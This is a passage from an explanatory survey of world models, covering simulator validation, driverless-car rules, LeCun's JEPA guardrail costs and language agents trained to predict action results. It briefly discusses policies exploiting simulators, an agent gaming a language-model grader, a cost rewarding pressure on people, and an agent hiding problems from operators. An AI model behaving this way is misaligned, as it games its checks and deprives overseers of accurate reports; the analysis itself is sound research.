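| 10,000 | 16 | 12 |
| 15,000 | 22 | 27 |
| 20,000 | 24 | 21 |
| 30,000 | 18 | 18 |
| 40,000 | 17 | 19 |

NVIDIA highlights the increase from 22 to 27 successes at 15,000 steps, but the researchers had adjusted the text description of the scene using that version of the policy and those starting positions. Across all six versions, the totals were almost the same, at 114 successes out of 192 with ordinary graphics and 117 out of 192 with Transfer. The version with 20,000 steps did best with ordinary graphics and the one with 15,000 did best with Transfer, so a team's choice of version would have depended on which simulator it used.

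A higher success rate would not show that a simulator is more realistic, since an unrealistically easy simulator would also produce one. This test took place only in simulation, and someone would have to run the same policies on a real robot to find out which set of images better predicts real performance.

NVIDIA acknowledges much of this in its report, writing that showing a simulator to be good enough for a particular use "still requires independent validation". Most of its tests of the robot simulator replay recorded actions and compare the generated video with the real one. NVIDIA lists contact between objects, success at tasks and how a policy behaves when it is in control as needing separate tests. The last matters because a policy may choose actions that never occur in the recordings, and it begins to exploit the simulator through such actions.

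### Driving in generated streets

A generated simulator can show what a car's cameras would have seen if the car had braked a second earlier, which carmakers' large archives of driving video cannot. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, NVIDIA's AlpaGym trains driving policies by reinforcement learning and works with OmniDreams, which generates camera images that respond to the policy's actions. In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo announced a driving simulator that builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 world model. It generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements that Waymo's cars use to judge distance.

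The driving version of NVIDIA's Cosmos simulators takes the road layout and the movements of other vehicles as inputs, and generates what up to 11 cameras and a lidar would record. This makes it easy to specify a test, such as a van pulling out in front of the car. But the images can look realistic even when the other vehicles' behaviour is not. If the engineers' model of other drivers makes them give way too often, the policy will learn to expect the same from real drivers.

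Here too, there is a trade-off between speed and quality. With seven cameras, the fast version reached 23 frames per second on 32 graphics chips, below the 30 that the video requires. On 91 recordings held back from training, it scored 7.3 for technical image quality, compared with 9.0 for the slow version, and its cameras agreed less well with one another, though its videos were slightly closer to real ones in one respect. Like most of the robot tests, these tests measure images, so they don't show whether a car would make the same decisions in the simulator as on the road.

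### How a simulator earns trust

Simulated trials are cheap, but running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how a policy performs in the simulator. Comparing individual simulated and real trials makes it possible to correct for the difference. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated trials. Its developers then run 50 trials on a real robot and repeat each one in simulation from the same starting position. The outcomes match in 46 trials, only the simulated robot succeeds in three, and only the real robot succeeds in one. The simulator is too optimistic by two successes in 50, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 76%. The margin of error is

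1.96 × √(0.16/2,000 + 0.0784/50) ≈ 8 points

where 0.16 is the variance of the simulated outcomes and 0.0784 is the variance of the difference between the paired outcomes. The 50 real trials alone would give a margin of about 12 points, so the simulator helps. But almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 comparisons, and a million more simulated trials would hardly reduce it. If the outcomes had disagreed in 20 of the 50 trials, the simulator would not have narrowed the margin at all.

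The real trials must also be new, because a simulator will usually match the recordings its developers used to build or adjust it, as the apple test illustrates.

Rare events are the hardest to check. Nvidia says Cosmos can generate robot collisions and unusual road events that are difficult or unsafe to record repeatedly (Axios, *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model*, 2026). That is a strong reason to use a simulator, but the shortage of recordings also makes it hard to know whether the generated events are realistic. If a certain kind of crash happens once in every 100 million kilometres of human driving, a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover about 300 million kilometres without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes is no higher. Developers can instead test the parts of a rare event separately, such as how far a car slides on a wet road or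 how soon its sensors detect a pedestrian at night, but this leaves the combination untested and cannot reveal a kind of event that nobody thought to include.

Regulators have begun to set conditions for such evidence. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted international requirements for fully driverless systems, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

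Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, explains that they relied on evidence about the whole safety process instead of explicit performance figures, and combined simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. Track tests can therefore provide real results to compare with a simulator's results for the same tests. A proposed amendment from June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. That would help an inspector notice, for example, that a company had used a simulator checked only in dry weather to argue that its cars are safe in snow.

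Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in use and report on their performance, which will produce records of real events that no developer could have used to adjust the simulator beforehand. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

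## LeCun's joint-embedding architecture and its claim to be controllable by design

Simulators such as Dreamer 4 and Cosmos predict what a camera will record. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks this wastes effort on detail that no decision depends on. A robot reaching for a cup, for example, can ignore the leaves moving outside the window. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that predicts an abstract summary of the next situation and picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost, a measure of how undesirable their results would be. LeCun also argues that such an agent would be easier to control than a language model, because engineers could write safety rules into the cost.

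### The parts of the design

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensors, and the world model predicts how that state would change under a proposed series of actions. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is high if the state is bad. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. LeCun (2023) describes both reasoning and planning in this design as "energy minimization", where energy means the cost.

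The cost module consists of an intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. Its role is roughly that of pain and hunger in animals. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost so the agent can judge states beyond the end of its plan, much as Dreamer 4's value function does.

For the world model, LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor then estimates the embedding of a missing or later observation from the embedding of what the system can see. Nothing in the training reconstructs the image. In Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, the version for video, training minimises

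‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where y is a video, x is the same video with patches removed, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing patches. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual embeddings. Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and sg ("stop-gradient") prevents training from adjusting that copy directly.

### Why the training can collapse

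In next-token prediction, the right answer is the actual next token in the data. In a JEPA, the encoder also produces the answer that the predictor has to match, so the system can reduce its error by making the answers easier to predict. If it multiplied every embedding by one-tenth, the error would fall by 90% even though the predictor had learned nothing. At the extreme, the encoder maps every video to the same point, which makes the prediction perfect but the embedding useless, because it no longer distinguishes one video from another.

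The slow copy in V-JEPA 2 is one remedy, because the targets change only gradually and the encoder cannot simply move them to match the predictor's output. VICReg, another method, penalises the encoder if any coordinate of the embedding varies too little or if two coordinates carry the same information. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so it incurs a large penalty.

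*Critiques of World Models* (2025), by Eric Xing and colleagues, argues that these remedies leave the underlying problem unsolved. A model trained only to predict its own embeddings can do so accurately even when those embeddings omit facts that matter, so the paper recommends also training it to reconstruct the observation. It also argues that searching for a plan at every step is too slow, and favors training a policy inside the world model in advance.

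### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video without any record of actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It predicts the next frame's embedding from the earlier frames, the arm's position and the action. Because it uses the action, it is a world model in the strict sense, while the first stage only learns how scenes tend to look and move.

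To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

Σ c(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the embedding, a is the action and c is the cost, which for V-JEPA 2 is the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal picture. The planner samples many candidate actions, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones close to them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and plans again, which keeps prediction errors from building up unchecked.

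The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any data there or training it on the tasks or on rewards. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. It grasped the cup in 65% of attempts but the box in only 25%. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes using a Cosmos video generator. That supports LeCun's argument against generating pixels, although 16 seconds is still far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and to move objects it needed pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the final one.

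### What the 2026 proofs guarantee

*Critiques of World Models* had asked what ties an embedding to the world. A partial answer came in May 2026 from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* They suppose that a set of hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, generates the images the encoder sees. Each variable is independent, has a Gaussian distribution and changes between two moments according to

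z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z is the earlier value, z′ is the later one, ρ is the correlation between them and η is random noise. LeJEPA's training pulls the embeddings of the two moments together while keeping the embeddings Gaussian. The proof shows that the best possible encoder then recovers the hidden variables exactly, up to a rotation or reflection.

Any encoder that bends the variables gets a worse score than one that leaves them straight, because curved versions of a variable are harder to predict. If a variable's correlation with its later value, ρ, is 0.9, the quadratic part of any distorted version has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and the cubic part 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A proof-checking program verified the argument, except for some standard background results that were assumed.

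Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse, that among worlds whose variables are independent and change in this general way, only Gaussian ones carry the guarantee. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. A linear function of the joint angles explained 95% of the variation in the embeddings when they drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50% when they used recordings of an arm pursuing goals. Even with the recordings, each angle could be estimated fairly well from the embedding at the best setting. The recordings violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

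They recommend training on exploration that resembles a random walk. This is practical for a simulated robot arm, but a hospital or a chemical plant can't collect data by trying things at random, and records of competent people at work are goal-directed rather than random.

The theorem also concerns states, not the effects of actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that it leaves the controlled transition unidentified, so a system may represent the present correctly and still be wrong about what an action will do. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives conditions under which training with actions recovers the individual causal variables, and notes that accurate prediction does not in general recover them. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound how much worse a plan can be than the best one, given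 the error left after training. In their experiments, predicting embeddings held up better than predicting the raw input when observations were unpredictable, which is the case LeCun had in mind.

### How current models fail

LeCun also co-wrote *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month and concludes that current world models "remain brittle". Its main test was Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Under familiar conditions, LeWorldModel, a small JEPA from earlier in 2026, succeeded 94% of the time. PLDM, another JEPA, succeeded 78% of the time, and DINO-WM, which plans with a frozen encoder trained on a large collection of images, 92%. In a second task with cubes, however, a policy that only imitated experts succeeded 84% of the time, against 72% and 62% for the two JEPAs.

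In separate trials, the researchers changed one feature of the Push-T scene at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful plans.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Colour of the agent | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Size of the agent | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Shape of the agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |

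The colour of the background has no effect on how a block moves. A JEPA is supposed to ignore such details, but these models couldn't have learned from their training data that the colour was irrelevant. Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to failure. Errors grew as scenes became less familiar, but successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors, so an operator couldn't rely on a low error to mean that a plan was safe.

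Larger encoders may be more robust. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, on simulated manipulation tasks with corrupted or partly hidden images. V-JEPA 2.1 completed fewer than half of its attempts (83 of 180), but an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels completed only one and another rival completed 12. This is some of the best evidence against the recommendation in *Critiques of World Models*, at least for planning from poor images.

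Other researchers have tried to fix the planning itself. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) predicts a whole future path instead of one step at a time, which reduced the damage from irrelevant visual changes in four simulated environments. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the last layers of the encoder and predictor each time the system replans, so it can adjust to new colours or a lighter object. But a system that changes while running is harder to approve in advance, because inspectors would be testing a different version from the one the robot ends up using.

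### Guardrails in the cost

LeCun's safety argument starts from the planner, which chooses actions only by minimising a cost. If engineers include a guardrail term that penalises harm, the planner has to score every plan on it before the agent can act. Language models have no such step in their basic design. Training makes harmful answers less likely, and a filter may check the text, but a model can produce its next token without calculating the consequences.

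An invented example shows how a guardrail would work and what it depends on. A kitchen robot can carry a hot pan past a child or take a detour. The quick route has a task cost of 2 and a 1% chance of a collision. The detour has a task cost of 5 and a 0.1% chance. If the guardrail charges 1,000 for a collision, the expected costs are

quick route: 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 12

detour: 5 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 6

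The robot takes the detour. Suppose instead that the world model was trained on few examples of children and estimates the risk of the quick route at 0.2%. The quick route's cost falls to 4, and the robot walks past the child. A rule against any plan with a risk above 0.5% would not help, because the robot would calculate that the quick route complied. The guardrail restricts what the robot predicts it will do, so it protects the child only to the extent that the prediction is right. Searching over many plans worsens the problem because it makes model exploitation more likely.

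Someone also has to write the guardrail. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued that LeCun's design has an unsolved technical alignment problem. The difficulty is in defining the intrinsic cost. For the aircraft in the ACAS X simulations, engineers could define a near collision as a distance in feet. A JEPA's state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and nobody knows which combination of them represents a person who is frightened or has been deceived. Engineers could train a classifier on examples of harm, but then the guardrail would be another learned component and would make its own mistakes in unfamiliar situations. The design's critic module adds a further learned estimate on top of it.

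A cost function that measures the state correctly may still reward the wrong thing. If the cost falls when people say they are satisfied, a plan that pressures them into saying so will score as well as one that satisfies them. The reply to Byrnes proposes changes to the architecture that might address this problem. LeCun expects engineers to refine guardrails repeatedly, as they did with jet aircraft. That worked in aviation partly because crashes are visible and investigators can examine them, but an agent that had learned to hide problems from its operators would leave less to investigate.

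In 2026, Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in the embedding gives the same result as planning in the real variables if the cost does not change when the variables are rotated. The distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal is rotated too. A rule such as "Keep the temperature below 80 degrees" does not, because it refers to one variable, and the rotation may have spread the temperature across the whole embedding. Engineers could use labelled examples to locate it, but the theorem alone doesn't provide the guardrail. *DSReg* (2026) makes a similar point about monitors that track a single factor, and presents a training method that recovers each variable separately but doesn't determine their order or signs.

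Distance itself can be a dangerous cost. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, gives the example of a cup that slides and a cup that tips over. The two pictures look similar, so a JEPA may place them close together, although only the slide can be undone. In Hu's simulated cup task, planners using three standard methods of preventing collapse failed in 38% to 52% of trials when the goal was forty steps away, mostly through irreversible events. Hu replaces the ordinary distance with one that depends on direction:

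d(x → y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

If x is (3, 1) and y is (1, 2), the distance from x to y is 1 and the distance back is 2. Training makes the distance from one state to another short when the second often follows the first in the recordings. Because a tipped cup never stands up again, the distance from tipped to upright becomes long without anyone labelling tipping as bad. This distance distinguished irreversible changes from other changes almost perfectly in four small simulated environments, where LeWorldModel did about as well as guessing. But irreversibility is only one kind of harm, and some irreversible actions, such as removing a tumour, are the purpose of the task.

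*GURU* (2026), a proposal for running spacecraft and nuclear reactors, does not rely on the cost function alone. It treats the JEPA as one "carefully bounded component" and adds two safeguards: symbolic verification, which checks outputs against formal rules, and a gate that makes the system refuse to act when a situation is too unlike its training data. The gate would need a better signal than prediction error, which gave no warning of trouble in Push-T.

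### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to build these systems at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI). Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Fortune* that AMI raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, previously built Nabla, which is AMI's first development partner, according to Capacity. Nabla's prediction that world models will give regulators an audit trail therefore comes from a company with an interest in the approach.

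Outsiders know little about AMI's products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report from September 2026. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. The two May papers that LeCun co-wrote are public, with code, but they list his affiliation as New York University and test small simulated systems. Outsiders cannot yet check whether guardrail costs work in anything AMI intends to sell.

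### Are language models a dead end?

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that language models are useful and handle symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In his view, a child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The evidence is now against this claim if it means that text prediction will soon stop improving models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's own measurements of how well its models predict unseen text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average penalty per token in next-token training, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the logarithms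 are natural, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

The pace has also increased. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. In that case the recent rate may not last, but either way there is no sign of a plateau, as Raschka (2026) also concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

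By these figures, next-token prediction accounts for only part of the progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pachocki thinks such methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. LeCun could answer that the models improved by learning from the results of their actions, which text prediction alone does not provide.

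LeCun's claim is more plausible for the physical world. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code, and a better score there is weak evidence of whether a robot can tell a sliding cup from a falling one. V-JEPA 2 used 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to move cups, though it often failed to pick up a box. The two approaches can also work together. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and on several tests the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size.

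## Language agents trained to predict what their actions will do

A language model that works as an agent edits files, runs commands or clicks through websites. The result of each action usually comes back as text, such as an error message or a list of search results, so developers can train the model to predict that text without building a separate simulator. They hope the agent will choose better actions if it can predict their results. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this training can make predictions much more accurate, but their results conflict on whether the added accuracy is what improves the agent's choices.

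### Predicting what a program does

Most language models learn computer code as text. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, presents Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that also learned what code does when it runs. Between general pretraining and post-training, the team trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which recorded actions and their results.

One part came from more than 120 million Python functions. The team ran each function and recorded the variables after every line. Take this function:

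```
def add_up(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(n):
        total += k
    return total
```

Calling add_up(3) produces the following trace, in which the action is the line that runs and the state is the set of variables.

| Action | Change in the state |
|---|---|
| call add_up(3) | n = 3 |
| total = 0 | total = 0 |
| for k in range(n) | k = 0 |
| total += k | total stays 0 |
| for k in range(n) | k = 1 |
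| total += k | total = 1 |
| for k in range(n) | k = 2 |
| total += k | total = 3 |
| for k in range(n) | no change, and the loop ends |
| return total | the function returns 3 |

CWM receives the program and a starting point, then predicts each line that will run and the variables that result.

The other part was 3 million records of language agents fixing software. For some tasks, the team broke a working program, for example by swapping two variables, and asked an agent to repair it. Other tasks came from real bug reports. The team kept the failed attempts because they also show what commands do. CWM learned to predict both the agents' commands and the computer's responses.

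On a test of predicting the output of short Python functions, the finished model was right 87.7% of the time when it wrote out a trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary words, though the traces were less than half as long. Before the final reinforcement learning stage, traces had been more accurate, at 87.3% to 83.3%, so that stage improved the verbal reasoning but barely changed the accuracy of the traces. CWM also fixed 53.9% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, a good result in 2025 for an open model of its size. Its score fell to between 36% and 43% with other agent software, which suggests that some of its skill depended on the tools it had trained with.

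These scores do not show what the traces contributed, so the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data.

| Special training data | Program outputs predicted correctly | Software problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Records of code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus traces and agent records | 74.5% | 22.1% |

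Training on the traces greatly improved the model's predictions of what programs do but didn't help it fix more bugs. Training on the agent records helped it solve about 18 more of 500 bug-fixing problems. However, those records contain the agents' commands as well as the computer's responses, so the comparison can't show whether the model improved by learning what commands do or by imitating competent agents.

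### Where the code model goes wrong

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, looked for patterns in CWM's mistakes. Some traces exceeded the model's output limit because it writes out the state after every step. Many other mistakes involved strings, the pieces of text that a program manipulates. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on the short-function test but 73% of the wrong answers.

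To isolate the cause, Rahmani nested simple operations inside one another. CWM answered all 70 examples correctly with five nested operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data. With strings, it was right 75% of the time for two operations and 25% for five. It had been right 95.3% of the time on the same string operations individually, so if errors were independent, it should have gotten five nested operations right about 79% of the time.

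Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but inside the string "a-.-.b" they fall in different tokens. A model asked to split the string at "-." may therefore fail to find it. The problem comes from how the state is presented to the model. The orbit-predicting transformer had similar trouble with coordinates given as separate tokens.

A further test used programs that repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables. CWM's accuracy collapsed in programs of more than 64 steps. It usually failed by writing the wrong next line, even though the program was in its prompt, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the final state was right 90% of the time after 128 steps, which corresponds to about 99.9% accuracy per step. CWM had therefore learned the effects of these actions very well but lost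 track of its position in the program, as the taxi network lost track of its position on long rides. This is less of a problem for an agent predicting the effect of one command than for one simulating a whole program.

Python is also an unusual case because a computer can run the code and get the exact result. Predicting the result is more useful when a trial would be slow or risky, or when the response comes from a person.

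### Rewarding predictions that come close

An exact match is a poor standard for most text. If an agent predicts "You see a mug on the table" and the environment returns "On the table is a mug", the prediction is right, but next-token training penalises the difference in wording. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, reward an agent for getting the meaning right. The agent receives the recent history and an action, reasons about what will happen and writes a prediction ŝ of the next state. A separate, fixed network E turns the prediction and the real next state s into embeddings. The reward is

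r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The threshold τ is 0.2 in the main experiment, so the cosine must exceed 0.8. The agent makes eight predictions for each situation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight get the same reward, training doesn't favor any of them.

Yu and colleagues collected the training data by letting the agent act and recording what happened, without telling it whether it had completed the task. They removed most of the cases that were easy to predict. They tested the agent on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin, and on τ²-Bench, where the agent helps a simulated customer. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for ALFWorld and the more capable Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench.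 The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Supervised prediction of the next state | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Rewarded prediction of the next state | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Rewards for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised prediction, then task rewards | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Rewarded prediction, then task rewards | 87.9 | 43.7 |

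In supervised training, the agent had to reproduce the next state word for word. It also learned to answer without reasoning first, because the recordings contained no reasoning to copy. Its score on one test of general knowledge fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 2 after rewarded prediction.

In both benchmarks, the best agent learned to predict first and then practised with task rewards. In ALFWorld, its advantage over an agent trained with task rewards alone was largest on the tasks least like those in training, where it scored 90.1% against 79.2%, compared with 86.7% against 82.1% on more familiar tasks. One would expect an agent that had learned how its world works to do better in unfamiliar situations.

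The second stage does not always add much. When Yu and colleagues retested the τ²-Bench agents with a different language model playing the customer and a higher step limit, the agent trained only with rewarded prediction scored 45.3% and the two-stage agent scored 46.0%. The two-stage agent had earned its task rewards by practicing with the first simulated customer, so some of what it learned may have been specific to that customer.

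An embedding can also miss the detail that matters. In one example, an agent looking for a knife predicted that a countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The actual items included a spoon, two forks, a mug and two butter knives, but nothing that the game calls a knife. The two descriptions are similar, but an agent that relied on the prediction would waste a trip. Yu and colleagues therefore asked people to judge whether predictions captured everything critical to the task, without telling them which version of the agent had made each one. In ALFWorld, the share judged adequate rose from 11% to 67%, which confirms that the predictions improved, though a third were still inadequate.

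The researchers also tried replacing the embedding with a much larger language model that graded the predictions. Success rates were only 14.5% with pass-or-fail grades and 3.6% with partial credit. The grader sometimes gave high marks to answers that showed no understanding of what the action would do, and training made such answers more common. This resembles model exploitation, except that the agent exploited errors in the grader instead of a simulator.

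### The coin-flip test

An agent can improve during prediction training for reasons unrelated to its predictions. For example, it may learn to reason for longer or to stop repeating itself. In September 2026, Che, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by comparing four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first had no extra training. The second received the embedding reward for predicting the true next observation. The third received the same kind of reward, but the researchers had swapped the observations between training examples, so it was rewarded for matching the result of some other action. The fourth received a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, regardless of what it wrote.

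The researchers then ran each version 64 times on every ALFWorld task. The prompt listed the available actions at each step in one set of tests, while in the other the agent had to write a valid action itself. A separate language model judged whether the agent correctly predicted the effects of actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt, with list | Success within 64 attempts, with list | Success on one attempt, no list | Success within 64 attempts, no list |
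|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, agents rewarded for wrong predictions did almost as well as those rewarded for right ones. Coin flips reproduced 73% of the improvement on single attempts. True observations still gave the best single-attempt result, but without the list they gave the worst result of the three trained versions.

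An agent with a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt has about a 96% chance of completing it at least once in 64 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful when failures do no harm and someone can recognise a success, as when a program passes its tests. A doctor or a pilot usually gets one attempt, so single-attempt success rates are more relevant to trustworthy decisions.

The untrained agent could improve a lot without learning about kitchens, because 63% of its steps failed to produce a valid action, even with the list. After training with random, coin-flip rewards, only 20% did. The share of steps spent in loops fell from 25% to 2%, and the agent compared alternative actions more often. Che and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that language models can get better at mathematics when trained with rewards that carry little information about the right answer.

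Agents in ALFWorld can also recover easily from wrong predictions. In one case, an agent trained on mismatched observations reasoned that heating an apple in the microwave would not work because the apple was not inside. It tried anyway, which used only one of its 30 steps. The attempt heated the apple, and the agent completed the task.

### What the audit leaves standing

An earlier control by Yu and colleagues seems to contradict the coin-flip result. They used the same data and amount of training but rewarded the agent only for writing its prediction in the correct format. Its success rate in ALFWorld was 15.1%, barely above the 13.0% without training, so they concluded that their method's improvement came from learning to predict.

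The difference may come from how the training uses rewards. In the format test, once an agent has learned the format, all eight of its answers earn the same reward and the training signal disappears. Rewards assigned by coin flip are the same for all eight answers less than 1% of the time, so they keep changing the agent until training ends. If this explanation is right, the format test was too weak a control, because it removed most of the training along with the information. The two groups also used different recordings, so the explanation remains unproven.

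Another test by Che and colleagues shows that the content of the reward does have some effect. They calculated the rewards for true observations as usual but shuffled them among the eight predictions. Single-attempt success with the list fell from 37.3% to 28.4%, and success within 64 attempts fell from 83.9% to 71.5%. Shuffling the rewards for mismatched observations also reduced success, even though it made the agent's predictions more accurate. An agent can therefore benefit from a reward that is consistent but incorrect.

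The audit shows that when an agent acts better after prediction training, better predictions need not be the reason. The researchers found the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, where training on true observations raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72% but single-attempt success only from 0.7% to 1.7%. The pattern also appeared when a teacher model that had seen either the true observation or a mismatched one guided the predictions word by word. In a test with realistic websites, training with coin flips raised success within 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%, though the researchers did not train a version on true observations there.

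The audit does not refute planning with a world model. Its agents practised prediction during training, but the test did not require them to predict the results of several actions and choose the best. V-JEPA 2's planner does this, and it would choose badly if its predictions were matched to the wrong actions. The audit also left out the second stage, in which agents practise with task rewards, so it does not show whether coin flips could also replace the first stage of the 87.9% agent.

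All the agents were small, and the text-game results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model that could hardly act without help. More capable agents rarely write invalid actions, so they have less to gain from training that only reduces such errors. It is unknown whether they would gain more from accurate predictions. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues that offers some evidence, in a stricter setting, that accuracy helps. The networks that represented a Rubik's cube most accurately gained the most from later reinforcement learning.

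### Which predictions help

Most facts in the next observation do not affect what the agent should do. When an agent opens a fridge, the text may list ten items, but the agent needs to know whether it must put the apple down before it can cool it. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses what the agent learns to predict based on the agent's own uncertainty. In each situation, the agent writes down three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search program finds relevant events in recordings of other attempts. A larger language model, with 30 billion parameters, uses these events to correct the beliefs and answer the questions, and the agent learns to produce the resulting text.

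For an observation oₜ and action aₜ, the usual penalty and the new one are

−log p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

−log p(yₜ | oₜ)

where yₜ is the text that answers the agent's questions. The second penalty does not include an action, so this method does not train a world model in the strict sense. It teaches the agent to recall general rules about the environment before it acts.

The researchers then briefly trained every agent by imitation and gave each the same amount of reinforcement learning on the tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

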